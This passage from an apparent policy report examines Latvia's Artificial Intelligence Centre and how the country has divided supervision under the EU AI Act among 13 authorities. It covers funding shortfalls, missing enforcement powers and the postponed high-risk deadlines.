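The founders announced the Centre on 2 April 2025, but it had no director for months. On 22 July Rinkēvičs told VARAM's minister, Čudars, that the launch was too slow and made a poor impression on potential partners. Čudars's adviser replied that the ministry was choosing a director and would then set goals and deadlines with them, according to The Baltic Times' *Launch of practical operation of the Artificial Intelligence Centre is too slow* (2025).

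The first director soon left, and Puce took over around January 2026. In February, members of the Saeima's committee on public administration complained that the Centre had barely begun work and its director was still effectively the only employee. BB.LV's *Something went wrong with the artificial intelligence center* reports that the committee's chairman, Oļegs Burovs, threatened to raise the question of closing the Centre if it produced no concrete results within months.

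Puce answered that she was not completely alone, since the board contributed expertise and contacts and the secretariat supported her. She was building a team of four, including herself, but the Centre could not create the other posts until its legal framework was ready. Companies were already asking whether their ideas would suit the sandbox. Ozols, who sits on the board, added that Latvia had chosen an ambitious model that perhaps gave the Centre more rights than usual.

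The deputies were right that the Centre had produced little after ten months, but much of the delay was outside Puce's control. She had been in office for about a month, and the Cabinet had adopted the regulation for the special environment only in January. The government had created the Centre before settling how its unusual powers would work or who would pay for them.

### Money and results

The law allows state funding but does not guarantee any. According to the Cabinet of Ministers' *Izziņa 25-TA-320*, the three ministries on the board have to find any state money the foundation needs within their existing budgets. BB.LV's *Keeping it in mind* reported that the planned cost of the special environment was zero in 2026, 727,035 euros in 2027 and 410,920 euros in 2028. The zero means that the Centre and the institutions it consults had to do the work in 2026 without extra money.

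The Ministry of Finance opposed the regulation because VARAM had not identified a source of funding. In *Atzinumi 25-TA-781*, the ministry asked for concrete solutions and said VARAM had not explained whether new contributions to the foundation could help. It also noted that the 2026 budget bill would freeze the total number of publicly funded posts, with few exceptions. VARAM left the matter to the 2027 budget talks, and the Cabinet adopted the regulation anyway. It is unclear whether the Centre will receive the 2027 funding or how many of its four posts it has filled.

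On 5 March 2026 Rinkēvičs gave Puce three priorities for the year, according to Valsts prezidenta kanceleja (2026). The Centre has clearly met one, selecting projects for testing. On deepfakes, it has produced advice for voters, but no detection procedure is publicly known. The remaining priority was to work with people from the education sector to propose a practical framework for using AI responsibly in education. No such framework is known as of early December.

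The Centre has made more progress abroad. On 21 October it signed a three-year memorandum with New Nordics AI, a network that helps companies, researchers and public bodies in the Nordic and Baltic countries adopt AI. Latvia formally joined as a partner on 6 November, together with Estonia and Lithuania, and the Centre became Latvia's national contact point (Šimonytė, 2026, *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network*). The memorandum covers regional languages, business use of AI, digital skills and the practical implementation of the AI Act. Because the Centre has a team of only four, access to tools and methods that its neighbours have already tested could help it more than taking on another task.

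## Who supervises AI systems under the EU AI Act

Latvia has divided supervision of AI systems among 13 existing authorities, including the data protection inspectorate and the railway inspectorate. The division comes from VARAM's *Par Mākslīgā intelekta akta prasību ieviešanu* (2025), an informative report that the Cabinet considered on 25 February 2025.

Under the AI Act, each member state must name at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market or in use. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as the single point of contact. Each state must also list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, adopt rules on penalties, and give its authorities enough money and permanent staff who understand AI. States had to meet most of these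 duties by 2 August 2025.

Market surveillance authorities can monitor AI systems remotely, examine a developer's documentation, data sets and source code, and demand corrections, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

### How Latvia divided the work

VARAM coordinates implementation of the Act and works with the Commission. It also considered becoming the notifying authority but did not have the staff. The Ministry of Economics took the role because it already had the same task for other regulated products. The Latvian National Accreditation Bureau (LATAK) accredits and monitors the certifying organisations.

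The Ombudsman is responsible for fundamental rights and can demand documents about a high-risk system, for example when investigating discrimination. The Consumer Rights Protection Centre (PTAC) is the single point of contact. VARAM could not take that role because the Act reserves it for a market surveillance authority.

VARAM's *Tirgus uzraudzības iestāžu atbildību sadalījums atbilstoši MI aktam*, an annex to the report, assigns fields to the market surveillance authorities. The report itself sets out the Bank of Latvia's role.

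| Authority | AI systems it supervises |
|---|---|
| Consumer Rights Protection Centre (PTAC) | Machinery, toys, lifts, radio and pressure equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances, recreational craft, most motor vehicle approval rules and other products |
| Health Inspectorate | Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics |
| Civil Aviation Agency | Civil aviation and its security |
| Latvian Maritime Administration | Marine equipment on Latvian ships, together with PTAC |
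| State Railway Technical Inspectorate | Railway components |
| State Technical Supervision Agency | Agricultural and forestry vehicles |
| Road Traffic Safety Directorate | General safety of motor vehicles and protection of road users |
| State Service for Quality of Education | Education and vocational training |
| Data State Inspectorate (DVI) | All prohibited practices; biometrics, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and borders, courts and democratic processes |
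| State Security Service | Critical infrastructure |
| Military Intelligence and Security Service | Critical infrastructure |
| Office for Constitutional Protection | Critical infrastructure |
| Bank of Latvia | Systems that financial institutions under its supervision market or use |

Several authorities share the supervision, but PTAC covers 12 of the 20 product categories in the annex, and the DVI covers six of the eight fields of high-risk use.

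The three security services have this role because they already help oversee critical infrastructure. They would check, for example, an AI system that keeps a power grid safe. The annex does not divide this field among them, so it does not show an operator which service is responsible. The Act does not cover AI used solely for defence or national security.

### Why there is no single authority

The working group that prepared the Latvian rules chose a decentralised model because AI is used in so many fields that no single institution had the resources to penalise every violation. Most of the authorities were also already checking products under EU rules and a national market surveillance strategy for 2022–2026, so an inspector who knew medical devices, for example, would only have to learn about the AI inside them.

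This argument is good for products but weaker for high-risk uses such as hiring, where the DVI received the task even though the State Labour Inspectorate knows the field. The DVI knows data protection law, but it will also have to judge whether a recruitment tool is accurate and whether an employer supervises it properly.

### Three examples

The high-risk duties for the three systems below do not begin until December 2027, so these examples show how the division of supervision should work from then on.

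A customer who believes that a bank's AI credit-scoring system assessed them unlawfully can complain to the Bank of Latvia, which investigates and can fine the bank. Its powers come from the Saeima's *Law on Digital Operational Resilience and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in financial markets, adopted on 11 September 2025. A bank that breaks the rules for users of high-risk systems faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

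PTAC licenses non-bank consumer lenders and supervised 38 of them in 2025, according to its *2025 Publiskais pārskats*. The financial markets law does not list these companies as covered, so the DVI would supervise credit scoring by a lender with only a PTAC licence. Two people rejected by similar software, one at a bank and one at a non-bank lender, could therefore have to complain to different authorities. PTAC would not investigate the non-bank lender's AI, even though it knows that lender best.

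If a school used AI to grade exams, a pupil or parent would complain to the State Service for Quality of Education, which would investigate but could not fine a state or municipal school. It might be able to fine the company that made the software, but only if Latvian law gives it that power, and no amendment doing so is known. If the school also used a camera to infer pupils' emotions, that case would go to the DVI, because the Act generally bans the practice in schools and workplaces.

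The DVI would receive and investigate a complaint about a police biometric system, consulting specialists in police work. It could demand changes but not fine the police. The Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except in narrow cases, and each state must first pass a law that allows those exceptions, as VARAM's *Atbildīgo institūciju atbildību sadalījums MI akta minētās saziņas, informēšanas un sadarbības kārtības* notes. Latvia has no single set of rules for AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, so the DVI would have to apply the AI Act alongside data protection and other laws.

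PTAC is the public's contact point, so people can ask it which authority is responsible. In all three cases, the Ombudsman could also request the system's documentation if protecting someone's rights required it.

### Gaps in the powers

In its own report, VARAM identified several weaknesses. Four of the authorities (the State Technical Supervision Agency, the Maritime Administration, the Road Traffic Safety Directorate and the Civil Aviation Agency) have no power to conduct administrative offence proceedings, the usual Latvian procedure for imposing fines. If one of them finds a violation, an official from another body responsible for the field has to open the case and impose the penalty. This adds a handover to cases that are already technical, and the second official may know little about the AI system.

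The Ombudsman can only make recommendations, but under the AI Act it may need to have a system technically tested or a violation penalised. VARAM's solution was to amend the laws on the market surveillance authorities so that those authorities would act at the Ombudsman's request. Without those amendments, the Ombudsman can obtain documents but may struggle to get any problems found in them addressed.

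Technical expertise is also scarce. When VARAM wrote the report, Latvia had 11 certified forensic experts in information technology. They specialise in examining data on computers, phones and similar devices, which is different from testing whether a model discriminates. Authorities can also call on scientists and other specialists without a certificate. But analysing source code requires AI specialists, and VARAM noted that the state's job catalogue had no equivalent post and that such people usually earn more than the state pays.

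### Why public bodies will not pay fines

The AI Act lets each state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Latvian officials asked the Commission whether a state could rule out such fines altogether, and the Commission replied that it could. VARAM pointed out that EU data protection law leaves states the same choice and that Latvia had already taken this approach in its National Cybersecurity Law. It proposed other forms of liability instead, such as disciplinary action against officials.

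Exempting ministries from fines is reasonable in principle, since a fine would mostly move money from one part of the public budget to another. But disciplinary action works poorly when no one person is to blame. A harmful benefits system may result from a rushed procurement, poor data and several managers' decisions, and punishing one official would not fix it. The authorities can still order corrections, which will probably matter more than penalties in the public sector. Those orders will need to be firm, because most state institutions surveyed by Valsts kontrole had not assessed the risks of AI.

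### Staff and money

Six bodies told VARAM that they needed 15 more posts between them. VARAM's *MI akta īstenošanai nepieciešamā kapacitāte un resursi* gives the costs, which add up as follows for 2026:

| Body | Posts requested | Cost in 2026, euros |
|---|---|---|
| PTAC | 4 | 354,849 |
| DVI | 4 | 190,498 |
| VARAM | 2 | 156,558 |
| Health Inspectorate | 2 | 111,544 |
| Ombudsman | 2 | 106,222 |
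| LATAK | 1 | 51,985 |
| Total | 15 | 971,656 |

The total would rise to about 1.03 million euros in 2028. PTAC's share includes equipment, changes to its information system and, from 2027, 60,000 to 70,000 euros a year for product testing. LATAK would pay for its post from its own revenue.

These sums are modest for supervising AI in a whole country, and they include no posts for the State Service for Quality of Education or the three security services. All four of the DVI's posts were for lawyers, although VARAM described a need for people who also understand AI technology. According to one chapter of the report, the Ministry of Economics needs more resources to act as notifying authority, but according to another, it asked for no posts and would manage within its budget.

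The bodies requested the money during preparation of the 2025 state budget. The government granted a reduced amount to the Ombudsman and refused the other requests. The Cabinet decisions set out in the report rule out additional posts for AI supervision. From January 2026, the institutions were to use posts already available in their ministries or in a "vacancy bank" of unfilled posts. They could ask for more money in later budgets, but without it they would do only what they could afford.

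Before the Cabinet discussed the report, the DVI refused to approve the draft in its formal opinion of 30 October, *Atzinumi 24-TA-2633* (Datu valsts inspekcija, 2024). It warned that without more money it could perform the new tasks "only to a limited extent", and VARAM copied this warning into the final text. PTAC similarly said it could supervise AI systems only if it received the necessary money, equipment and staff.

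The plan to use vacancies looks difficult for the Datu valsts inspekcija (DVI). According to its annual report, it had 34 permanent posts in 2025 and employed 32 people on average, so its own vacancies would not have covered the four posts. Its data protection checks also rose from 991 in 2024 to 1,396 in 2025. The DVI did begin an internal process for applying the AI Act.

PTAC is larger, with 112 staff and funding of 5.68 million euros in 2025. It spent 1.54 million of that on introducing and supervising new EU regulations. The examples in its annual report include rules on batteries, accessibility and consumer credit, but not the AI Act. It is unclear whether either authority has filled any AI posts in 2026.

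### What Latvian law now provides

An authority cannot impose fines just because an informative report names it. VARAM's *Nepieciešamie grozījumi normatīvajos aktos* therefore lists 14 sets of changes to laws and regulations, all due by 2 August 2025. The changes cover the duties of PTAC and the Health Inspectorate, the Ombudsman's powers, cybersecurity requirements and the authorities' power to impose penalties.

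The financial markets law is the only item on the list known to have been adopted, and it was about six weeks late. The Bank of Latvia can impose the AI Act's maximum fines on a company for a prohibited practice, order it to stop, and bar a responsible person from their duties for up to two years. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the fixed sum or the share of turnover, whichever is lower. The Bank normally publishes the names of those it penalises. Companies can appeal directly to the Regional Administrative Court, and an appeal suspends a fine but not an order to stop.

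No equivalent law is known for the other authorities. The DVI's position is the most worrying because it supervises every prohibited practice outside finance. None of the 14 items on the list specifically covers the DVI, and the Ministry of Justice, through which the Cabinet oversees it, is responsible for none of them. But the Cabinet told all ministries to look for further necessary amendments by 1 May 2025, so a later bill may have dealt with this. If none has, the DVI can still fine organisations for violating data protection law, but its power to impose the AI Act's penalties is doubtful.

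No fine or other enforcement decision under the AI Act is known in Latvia as of early December 2026. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its penalties chapter since August 2025, so there has been time for a first case, but most of the duties that would lead to complaints have not yet taken effect.

### The new dates for high-risk systems

The EU postponed those duties in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted the amendment in June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation, the new dates are:

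- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The European Union's *Digitālā Omnibus regula par mākslīgo intelektu* (2026), the Latvian text of the amendment, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that developers need were late, and so were the national systems for supervision and certification. Latvia had named its authorities on time, but its missing powers and posts are examples of the second problem. It now has another year to fill these gaps before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

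The amendment kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed the deadline for setting up a national regulatory sandbox by a year, to 2 August 2027, so Latvia is not yet late.

The amendment also gave supervisors more work by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against such use. The Cabinet assigned all prohibited practices to the DVI, so the DVI should supervise this ban too, although VARAM's 2025 table lists only the original eight practices. The added work is demanding for the DVI, which had asked for four lawyers and no engineers.

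### Latvia compared with other member states

Latvia was quick to choose its authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Latvia was one of them. An April copy of the list marked three of the eight as awaiting final national adoption. Lithuania also had a confirmed contact point, its communications regulator, while Estonia's entry was blank. The list records only formal designation, so a listed country may still have no one who can investigate a model.

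Latvia's reliance on existing institutions is common. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a comparison of national plans, found that member states mostly preferred existing institutions to new authorities and usually gave data protection authorities some of the work. This approach has produced about 2,000 market surveillance authorities across the EU, according to the law firm CMS in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. CMS warns that each could interpret the same rules differently. It considers a single regulator simpler but impossible, because AI is spreading into every sector.

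Poland nevertheless plans to make a new commission its only market surveillance authority, according to interface's policy brief *Building a centralised national AI authority*. This would give people one place to complain and let the state concentrate its few AI specialists in one team. Poland has also taken longer than Latvia. A parliamentary committee was still considering the bill on 28 May 2026 before recommending that the Sejm, the lower house, pass it, according to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026). Latvia had divided up the tasks 15 months earlier.

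Latvia's small size is a strong reason to concentrate expertise. Thirteen authorities cannot each hire people who can test a model, and most will see too few cases to build up experience. But moving all supervision to a new body would separate AI from the product checks that PTAC and the Health Inspectorate already carry out. The new body would also need money, and the government has so far refused to fund 15 posts.

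A shared technical team would be a cheaper remedy. It could test systems for whichever authority was handling the case, while each authority kept its legal responsibility and its expertise in its field. Lithuania's approach to legislation is also worth copying. The Lithuanian Government's *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymas dėl Europos Sąjungos dirbtinio intelekto akto įgyvendinimo* (2026) is a single draft law covering the authorities' powers, complaints and investigations. A similar Latvian law could give the DVI and the other authorities the powers they lack in one step, instead of leaving each ministry to amend its own rules.
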